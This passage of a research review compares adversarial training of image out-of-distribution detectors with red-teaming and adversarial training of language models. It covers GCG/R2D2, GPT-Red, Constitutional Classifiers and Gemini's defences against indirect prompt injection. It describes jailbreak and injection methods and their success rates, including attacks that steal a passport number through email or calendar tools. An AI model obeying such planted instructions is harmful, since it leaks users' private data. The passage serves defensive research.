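Augustin and colleagues suggest that attacking outliers teaches the network to ignore spurious features, so that it becomes confident only when features of a class appear. Several of their own failure cases count against this explanation, because RATIO is highly confident in images with no such features. On some CIFAR-10 outliers, its confidence starts low, as intended, but reaches 100% as the image is changed, without any interpretable feature appearing. On others, its confidence is too high from the start.

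Failures on CIFAR-100 are concentrated in the classes "boy", "girl", "man" and "woman". Tiny Images contains many pictures of people, so training pushed the network towards low confidence near such pictures while also teaching it to recognise people. The unlabelled dogs created the same conflict, but here it seems to have made the altered images worse.

*Scalable Energy-Based Models via Adversarial Training* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the Fréchet inception distance (FID) of images generated by attacking OOD inputs. FID compares the features that a pretrained network extracts from generated and real images, and lower is better. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training scored 28.41 and RATIO 21.96. On CIFAR-100, adversarial training did slightly better, with 23.59 against 24.17 for RATIO. If attacked outliers were the main source of recognisable features, one would expect RATIO to score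 clearly better on both datasets.

*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) gives a more general explanation, attributing perceptually aligned gradients to off-manifold robustness. A model has this robustness if its output changes little when an image is made less realistic, so its gradient must point mostly towards other realistic images. In the paper's experiments, alignment was best at intermediate robustness, and weakly or excessively robust networks lacked it. Attacked outliers could contribute to this kind of robustness, but so could random noise or attacks on labelled images.

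In *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022) found that the reverse also holds, since training classifiers directly to have aligned gradients made them significantly more robust to attacks.

### Attacked outliers as samples

Energy-based models give a more precise account of how attacks on outliers can teach a network to draw. Such a model assigns each image an energy, and lower energy means a more probable image. JEM, the method behind JEM-0, obtains the energy from a classifier's logits:

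$$E(x,y)=-f_y(x),\qquad p(x,y)=\frac{e^{f_y(x)}}{Z}$$

where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one over all images and classes. Adding up the classes gives the energy of the image alone, which is the score that Botschen and colleagues used for detection.

Calculating Z takes far too much computation, but training can avoid it. Each update lowers the energy of real images and raises the energy of images to which the model assigns high probability. JEM finds these high-probability images by starting from noise and repeatedly stepping towards lower energy, adding a little random noise each time. This procedure, called Langevin sampling, is slow and often unstable.

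In 2022, Yin, Li and Rohde, in *Learning Energy-Based Models With Adversarial Training*, showed that an attack on an outlier does nearly the same job. For a discriminator D(x) = σ(f(x)), where σ squeezes f into the range from 0 to 1 and the energy is −f, the two kinds of step are:

$$\text{Langevin: } x_{i+1}=x_i+\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\nabla_x f(x_i)+\text{noise}\qquad\quad \text{PGD: } x_{i+1}=x_i+\lambda\,\frac{\nabla_x f(x_i)}{\|\nabla_x f(x_i)\|_2}$$

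PGD and Langevin sampling both change an image so that the network scores it as more real. Unlike Langevin sampling, PGD adds no noise and moves the same distance at every step. It also starts from a photograph and stops after a few steps, far too few for its results to follow the model's distribution.

At first, the discriminator gives high scores to many images that look nothing like the training data. The attacks find these images, and training lowers their scores. Eventually, the main way left to raise an outlier's score is to make it look like the training data. Training can only correct the scores of images that the attacks reach, so the attacks need to start from varied images. On CIFAR-10, using Tiny Images as the outliers gave better pictures than using CIFAR-100, and using a single class of CIFAR-100 gave the worst.

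The usual discriminator loss also keeps training stable. Its update raises f on real images with weight 1 − σ(f) and lowers it on attacked outliers with weight σ(f). When f reaches 4 on a real image, for example, the weight is only 0.018, so training barely raises f further. When Yin, Li and Rohde removed these weights, the gap in f between real and attacked images grew until the computation overflowed.

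The drawback is that the discriminator learns which images are possible, but not how common they are. At the theoretical optimum, D is exactly ½ for every image that the data distribution can produce, so a common kind of dog and a rare one get the same score. For all other images, D is at most ½.

This method reached an FID of 13.21 on CIFAR-10, compared with 38.4 for JEM and 2.20 for a leading generator of the time. Yin, Li and Rohde describe it as a binary variant of RATIO. It detected attacked OOD images about as well as RATIO did. At an L2 budget of 1, its AUROC was 81.6% on SVHN and 70.3% on CIFAR-100, while RATIO scored 81.3% and 73.0%.

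An early failure on photographs of faces suggests that low confidence alone doesn't explain the recognisable changes. Within a few hundred updates, the discriminator separated real faces from attacked outliers with 100% accuracy, but the attacks hardly changed the outliers and added no facial features. Yin, Li and Rohde think the discriminator had found a few low-level features that were enough to tell the two apart. They solved the problem by penalising steep gradients on the input. A network can therefore reject attacked outliers without learning how to turn them into members of a class, and an attack produces recognisable changes only if following the slope of the network's confidence leads to a recognisable image.

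### Dual adversarial training

Yin, Zhang and colleagues extended this work to labelled classes in *Joint Discriminative-Generative Modeling via Dual Adversarial Training* (2025). Their method, dual adversarial training (DAT), starts with an adversarially trained classifier and continues training it with two losses. The first is the ordinary adversarial training loss on labelled images. The second lowers the energy of real images and raises the energy of outliers that PGD has made look more like real images. RATIO instead trains the classifier to give attacked outliers equal class probabilities, which doesn't determine their energy.

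The table compares the three methods using results from the 2026 paper. Accuracy under attack uses an L2 budget of 0.5, and T is the number of PGD steps on each outlier.

| Data | Method | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial training | 92.43% | 75.73% | 28.41 |
| CIFAR-10 | RATIO | 92.23% | 76.25% | 21.96 |
| CIFAR-10 | DAT, T = 40 | 91.92% | 75.75% | 9.12 |
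| CIFAR-10 | DAT, T = 50 | 90.72% | 74.65% | 7.57 |
| CIFAR-100 | Adversarial training | 72.16% | 47.78% | 23.59 |
| CIFAR-100 | RATIO | 71.58% | 47.74% | 24.17 |
| CIFAR-100 | DAT, T = 45 | 65.76% | 45.94% | 10.73 |

DAT generates much better images than RATIO, but with slightly lower accuracy on CIFAR-10 and about six points lower on CIFAR-100. More attack steps improve the images and lower accuracy further. On ImageNet, the DAT network with the best images had an FID of 3.29, about the same as a specialised image generator (3.30). Its accuracy was 75.78%, down from 78.25% before the second stage of training.

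Yin, Zhang and colleagues also evaluated counterfactuals by attacking training images towards other classes and comparing the results with real images of those classes. RATIO needed an L2 budget of 8 to reach 89% confidence, with an FID of 43.18. DAT reached a similar confidence at a budget of 4, with an FID of 25.53. The comparison may be unfair to RATIO, whose confidence on in-distribution images is far too low without rescaling. If the confidences were not rescaled, RATIO would have to change an image more than DAT to reach the same confidence.

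DAT produced better images than RATIO but was generally worse at recognising OOD inputs, even when both losses used the same image augmentation. Yin, Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the different objectives. A network can therefore get better at making recognisable images while getting worse at rejecting unfamiliar ones, although the two abilities are related. DAT can also learn from attacked random noise instead of photographs, with reasonable image quality and no loss of accuracy.

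### Sparse changes and diffusion models

An L2 budget favours many small changes over a few large ones. On larger images, RATIO often produced a faint new animal on top of the old one, or several dog heads at once. In *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space*, Boreiko, Augustin and colleagues (2022) addressed this with a different limit on the changes and a search algorithm designed for that limit, Auto-Frank-Wolfe. Their method concentrates the changes in the parts of the image that matter for the target class and leaves more of the background unchanged. It still works only if the classifier being explained is robust.

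Turning dark hair blond changes many pixels but only one feature. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025) therefore calls for changes that are sparse in an interpretable feature space rather than in pixels. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) measures sparsity on the features of a separate network. The score is 1 if only one feature changes and 0 if all change equally.

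*Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2022), also from Hein's group, makes counterfactuals for ordinary classifiers. A diffusion model generates the image and the classifier's gradient steers it. An ordinary classifier's gradient can't steer well enough by itself, so the method borrows the gradient of a second, robust classifier:

1. Compute the gradient of the classifier to be explained and the gradient of the robust one.
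2. If the angle between them is at most 30°, use the robust gradient.
3. Otherwise, project the robust gradient onto a cone of 30° around the other gradient, and use the result.

The cone's angle is a compromise. At 15° or less, the images often showed no features of the target class, but with a wide cone they would explain the robust classifier instead of the intended one. This method works even if the explained classifier is not robust, but it still requires a second classifier that is.

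### Does a convincing picture explain the decision?

The helper can also make an explanation misleading. *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) measured the angle between the two gradients while generating counterfactuals for 100 images and found that it exceeded 60° in 97.73% of cases. In those cases, the projection puts the steering direction at the edge of the cone. A step of length 1 in that direction moves 0.87 along the explained classifier's gradient and 0.5 at right angles to it, and the helper alone determines the 0.5 part. The helper may account for even more of the visible change, since the ordinary gradient alone often produces no visible class features.

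*Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) tested this with a random classifier, whose gradients contain no useful information about the classes. The method still steered images towards the target class, which the paper attributes to the robust helper. A user could mistake these images for evidence that the random classifier had learned something.

The diffusion model can also cause some of the changes itself. In *Generating Realistic Counterfactuals for Retinal Fundus and OCT Images using Diffusion Models* (2023), an ordinary classifier's gradients added barely noticeable signs of disease to healthy eyes. When diseased eyes were changed to healthy ones, the diffusion model removed signs of disease even with the same weak guidance. Adding the robust classifier made the new lesions realistic, but it also makes it harder to tell which model produced them.

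For an ordinary classifier, the grainy image may be the more faithful explanation, because it shows that invisible noise can change the decision, a weakness that a realistic picture hides. RATIO, the sparse method and DAT use no outside models, so their pictures depend only on the classifier they explain. But that classifier is robust, so its pictures are little help in understanding an ordinary classifier trained on the same data.

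Image-quality scores can't settle the question either, because they measure realism. When Augustin and colleagues changed images to increase a RATIO network's confidence that they showed a fish, a person sometimes appeared, because many training photographs of fish include the angler. The result is a poor picture of a fish, but it correctly reveals that the classifier treats people as evidence of fish. Boreiko and colleagues used their sparse counterfactuals in the same way, to find ImageNet classifiers that relied on such accidental features.

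## What does this work suggest for training language models on inputs found by attack?

Developers of language models also search deliberately for inputs that make a model fail, which they call red teaming, and then train the model on those inputs. Some are jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get help that the model is meant to refuse, such as help with making a chemical weapon. Others are prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker plants in material the model reads while working for a user, such as a line in an email asking for the user's files.

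### How far the comparison goes

The main parts of outlier training have rough counterparts in this work:

| Image detectors | Language models |
|---|---|
| Attacked outlier | Harmful or misleading prompt found by search |
| Low confidence on the outlier | Refusal of the request |
| Worse detection on unattacked images | Refusal of harmless requests |
| Perturbation budget | No agreed counterpart |

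These pairings are an analogy. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), a standard set of tests for jailbreaks, makes a related comparison between red teaming and small perturbations in general, not attacks on OOD detectors. An image attack makes a small change that preserves the meaning, while a red teamer may write any prompt. Adversarial training therefore smooths an image classifier's output around each example, but for a language model it restricts which outputs are possible.

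Text has no equivalent of the pixel budget for images, which makes it harder to say what the right response to an attacked input is. Changing every pixel by one brightness level can't turn a mailbox into a stop sign, so the right response is the same for every change within that budget. In text, adding the word "not" can reverse a request, and a request can keep its meaning even when every word is rewritten. Researchers can limit where or how much an attacker writes, but neither limit guarantees that the right response stays the same.

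Refusal is also a behaviour rather than a score, so there is usually no threshold to move and no AUROC to calculate. Researchers report the attack success rate, which is the share of attacks that produce the unwanted behaviour, and they need to count refused harmless requests separately. Refusals can also be hard to recognise. Mazeika and colleagues tested automatic judges on replies that begin with a refusal and then give the harmful answer. A common judge that looks for refusal phrases classified 45.2% of these replies correctly, while their own judge classified 95.7% correctly.

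When an input contains a prompt injection, the model should usually ignore the injected instruction and finish the task rather than refuse it. Like the altered stop sign, an email with a planted instruction is still a legitimate input, and the user still wants it summarised.

### The training loop

In general terms, the loop has four steps:

1. Search for prompts that make the current model fail.
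2. Check that each one is a real failure, and write or select the response the model should have given.
3. Train on these prompts and responses, mixed with harmless data so that the model stays useful.
4. Attack the updated model and repeat.

Mazeika and colleagues built this loop into a method called R2D2. Its search, GCG, changes the tokens of a prompt x to make a chosen harmful reply t more likely. Two losses then apply to the attacked prompt:

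$$L_{\text{away}}=-\log\big(1-f_\theta(t\mid x)\big),\qquad L_{\text{toward}}=-\log f_\theta(t_{\text{refusal}}\mid x)$$

where f_θ is the probability that the model assigns to a reply. If an attack has raised the probability of the harmful reply to 50%, the "away" loss is 0.69, and it drops to 0.01 once training has reduced that probability to 1%. Making one reply unlikely doesn't determine what the model writes instead, so the "toward" loss makes a fixed refusal more likely. Both have counterparts in image detection. The "away" loss has the same form as the outlier term in ATD, and the "toward" loss has the same form as the one in ATOM, with the refusal in place of the extra class.

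A third loss trains the model on harmless conversations, which R2D2 does not attack. ATOM's weakness against attacks on in-distribution images suggests that an attack could make the language model refuse a harmless request. R2D2's training does not directly protect against this.

The search is slow because a prompt consists of whole tokens, which can't be adjusted slightly the way PGD adjusts pixel values. GCG took 20 minutes per prompt on one GPU for models of the size used. R2D2 made 500 updates with eight attacked prompts each, so searching from scratch every time would have taken more than 1,300 GPU-hours. Instead, it keeps a pool of 180 prompts and continues the search on eight of them before each update. After every 50 updates, it resets a fifth of the pool to keep the attacks varied. The whole training run took 128 GPU-hours.

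Other work from 2024 avoids searching over tokens. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux and Günnemann, 2024) attacks the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model. Unlike tokens, embeddings can change by any amount, so gradient steps work on them, and the attacks take orders of magnitude less compute. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) applies PGD to activations deeper inside the model, with an L2 budget.

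Such methods again use a perturbation budget, but they apply it to embeddings. An attacker who writes text can produce only the embeddings of real tokens, so some of the training may defend against inputs that can't occur. Xhonneux and Günnemann nevertheless report that robustness to embedding attacks can carry over to text attacks. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) studies this kind of training in a simplified model, with an explicit limit on the change to the embeddings. According to *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026), a later method, MixAT, gets better results in a similar running time by adding some text attacks.

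### Does the result depend on which attacks the search finds?

For image detectors, the choice of outliers could matter as much as the attack on them. A similar problem arose in an early language experiment at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier to filter a story generator's output, rejecting any sentence in which a character gets hurt. They treated every injury the classifier let through as a catastrophic failure.

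The classifier went through three rounds of attack and retraining. Contractors first wrote failures by hand, a language model then paraphrased them, and finally the contractors wrote more with a tool that suggested word changes. Afterwards, the contractors took about twice as long to find a failure, 26 minutes instead of 13 with the tool and 44 instead of 20 without it. But on ordinary text, the original and final classifiers both missed only 2 of 2,447 injuries, which left little room to measure an improvement.

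Redwood Research's *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, published later in 2022, acknowledges that the result fell well short of the original aim. One researcher took only about 40 minutes to write a blatant injury that the final classifier accepted. Contractors had instructions to lower the classifier's score as far as possible while keeping an injury in the text, so most of their examples were borderline and training included few blatant failures.

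Redwood Research also suspects that the classifier learned to recognise features peculiar to the contractors' examples without becoming more robust in general. Outlier exposure had a similar problem when the network memorised the noise pattern in distorted images. One proposed remedy was to retrain much more often, so that old tricks stop working and attackers have to find new ones.

OpenAI later did this on a far larger scale. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained an attacking model, also called GPT-Red, at the same time as the models it attacked. They used reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely. For indirect prompt injections, the attacker could edit only certain untrusted material, such as one search result, and received no reward if it broke the rules. The defending model was rewarded for resisting the attack and completing the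 user's task, so refusing everything would not have earned the reward. Training GPT-Red took about as much computation as the reinforcement learning for one of OpenAI's recent production models.

In a smaller controlled experiment, Wallace and colleagues found that defenders became more robust when the attacker kept learning than when it stayed fixed. But an attacker that faced only one defender often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Adding defenders with different weaknesses made the attacks more varied. DOS also selects outliers with the goal of making them varied.

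A search for failures also finds mistakes in the labels. In one task, the defender was not allowed to output symbols or pictograms, so the attacker asked for an answer in Chinese. The automatic grader counted Chinese characters as a violation, and the defender lost even though the request was harmless. Wallace and colleagues describe such ambiguous cases as common tricks of their attackers. The search selects them, like the unlabelled dogs in the outlier pool, because the model appears to fail on them. Training on them then discourages a response that the model should give.

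### What does robustness cost on harmless requests?

The clearest measurements of this drawback come from separate classifiers that screen a language model's inputs and outputs. These classifiers produce a score and compare it with a threshold, so they are more like an OOD detector than a model's own refusals are.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, built such a system at Anthropic. They start with written rules that list forbidden topics, such as purifying restricted chemicals, and permitted ones, such as explaining school chemistry. A language model writes examples of both. Further steps translate and paraphrase the examples or disguise them with known jailbreak techniques. The training data also includes a separate pool of harmless requests. The permitted topics give the classifier examples on both sides of the boundary, and Sharma and colleagues consider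 them essential for limiting wrongful refusals.

The table shows what different projects measured on ordinary inputs. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a later version of the Anthropic system.

| Source | Measure on ordinary inputs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | Harmless sentences rejected | 25.5% before adversarial training, 24.5% after |
| Mazeika and colleagues | MT-Bench score for knowledge and conversation | 6.5 for a related model, 6.0 with R2D2 |
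| Sharma and colleagues | Refusals on production traffic | Up 0.38 percentage points |
| *Constitutional Classifiers++* | Refusals on production traffic | 0.05% |

Redwood's filter could still be useful while rejecting a quarter of harmless sentences because the generator could propose another, but a chat service can't ask its users for a different question. MT-Bench measures the quality of answers, so R2D2's drop of half a point doesn't show how many harmless requests it refuses.

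An increase of 0.38 percentage points means 3,800 more refusals per million requests, while a rate of 0.05% means 500 in total. Some of the refused requests were probably harmful, so the number of wrongful refusals may be lower. Image detectors usually face a much easier test. At 95% TPR, they reject 5% of in-distribution images, which is equivalent to refusing 50,000 of a million harmless requests. To meet the 0.05% standard, a detector would have to accept 99.95% of in-distribution images, and it would then accept at least as many OOD images as at 95% TPR, and probably far more.

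Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to break a prototype. In an estimated 3,000 hours or more, nobody found a jailbreak that drew answers to all ten test questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. But this prototype, which underwent the most human testing, refused substantially more requests than later versions. The low 0.38-point figure for refusals comes from a later classifier, which Sharma and colleagues tested with automated attacks.

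*Constitutional Classifiers++* shows that classifiers can use less compute without becoming less robust. The production version had a 43% lower rate of high-risk vulnerabilities found in testing than another classifier in the same study. It added only 3.5% to the compute needed to run the model, compared with 150% for the other classifier, though its refusal rate was slightly higher (0.050% compared with 0.038%). A first check that uses little compute passes only about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier that uses more.

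Developers give less precise evidence for models that are themselves trained to resist attacks. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a Google DeepMind report, argues that adversarial training doesn't always make a model worse, noting that a version of Gemini 2.5 matched other leading models on a public leaderboard. Wrongful refusals could still rise without showing up in a leaderboard score. To avoid harming quality, the researchers trained the model on its own responses from cases where it had completed the user's task and ignored the planted instruction.

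OpenAI's announcement *GPT‑Red* (2026) says that tests of ordinary capabilities and over-refusal found no harm to GPT-5.6, the model trained on GPT-Red's attacks. The announcement gives no refusal rates, so readers can't compare this claim with Anthropic's figures.

### Does resistance carry over to new attacks?

R2D2 trained a language model against only one attack, GCG, and the model resisted GCG best. Mazeika and colleagues report that GCG succeeded against it 5.9% of the time, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B Chat, which had been one of the hardest models to attack. The R2D2 model resisted every attack tested better than a similar model trained without R2D2, but the gains were smaller against attacks unlike GCG, including some in which another language model writes the prompts. Averaged over all attacks, two Llama 2 models were more robust than the R2D2 model, although GCG succeeded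 against them about five times as often.

The Gemini report allows a comparison between familiar and unfamiliar tools, because training included attacks that misuse an email tool but none that misuse a calendar tool. The table gives the success rates of attacks that try to steal a passport number. The researchers optimised these attacks separately against each model.

| Attack method | Email tool, Gemini 2.0 → 2.5 | Calendar tool, Gemini 2.0 → 2.5 |
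|---|---|---|
| TAP (natural language) | 99.8% → 53.6% | 100% → 94.6% |
| Actor Critic (natural language) | 66.2% → 40.8% | 96.8% → 59.6% |
| Beam Search (random-looking text) | 74.8% → 4.2% | 98.6% → 0% |

The report gives the overall reduction as about 47%, which is the average drop in percentage points. But an attacker would choose the best method, and the best one against the calendar tool still succeeded 94.6% of the time. Random-looking text was much easier to resist than fluent sentences, just as image detectors rejected attacked noise more easily than attacked photographs. The two Gemini models also differ in more than adversarial training, and the report suggests that Gemini 2.5's greater capability may have limited the improvement against natural-language attacks.

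The model looked much more robust when tested on old attacks. On 1,799 prompts with attacks made for Gemini 2.0, involving five tools absent from the adversarial training, the attack success rate fell from 92% to 18%. The researchers acknowledge that they would have overestimated the model's robustness if they had stopped there. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* also found that several other defences became less effective once attackers adapted to them.

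The calendar test holds out a tool but not a type of attack, because the same three methods produced the training and test attacks. Wallace and colleagues held out more, training GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and testing it on the stronger half. They also held out one dataset from each area of use, and the whole area of coding agents. The model resisted more than 50% of attacks in every held-out category and 89% in the best. In the weakest category, nearly half of the attacks may still have worked, although grading errors account for some of the failures.

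GPT-5.6 did better on attacks closer to its training. On prompts that imitate the model's own reasoning, a type of attack that GPT-Red discovered, resistance rose from 5.2% for GPT-5.1 to 95.9% for GPT-5.6. GPT-5.1 is several releases older, so other changes in training may have contributed to the rise. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, which are written by the user instead of hidden in other material. The held-out tests above used hidden injections, so the gap between their results and the 0.05% figure doesn't measure transfer alone.

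Attacks written by people provide a more independent test. After correcting one grading error, the researchers found that GPT-5.6 had resisted every attack in a public dataset from a 2025 red-teaming competition. But these attacks were fixed in advance and weaker than GPT-Red's. In OpenAI's version of the competition, human attacks succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 13% of scenarios and GPT-Red's in 84%. When GPT-Red attacked GPT-5.6 in the same setting and could test its drafts, it succeeded less than 4% of the time. This is strong evidence that GPT-5.6 resists the attacker used in its training, but a differently trained attacker might find other weaknesses.

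Screening classifiers also did well on jailbreaks held out of training. Sharma and colleagues report that their system refused more than 95% of them, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers. There is also some evidence that training on attacks can protect against longer attacks of the same kind. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* cites a 2025 study by Fu and colleagues, which found that training on attack strings of one length can protect against strings whose length grows with the square of the training length, so doubling the training length would quadruple the length covered. This finding does not extend to new kinds of attack.

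Training on attacks seems to transfer better in these language studies than in the image studies, where four detectors trained on attacked outliers did no better than undefended ones on corrupted images. One possible reason is that the language models trained on many tasks and several kinds of attack, while the image detectors usually trained on one pool of outliers and one kind of attack. The studies differ in too many other ways to confirm this.

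Developers don't claim to have a complete defence. Fortune (2025) quoted OpenAI as saying that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The Gemini researchers therefore combined adversarial training with a warning, placed after the untrusted text, not to reveal private information. In the calendar test, this reduced the success rate of the best attack on Gemini 2.5 from 94.6% to 6.2%. The same warning limited the attack to 10.8% on Gemini 2.0, which had no adversarial training against prompt injection, so most of the protection in this test came from the warning. The warning also has a drawback, because users sometimes want a model to share their private information with someone they trust.
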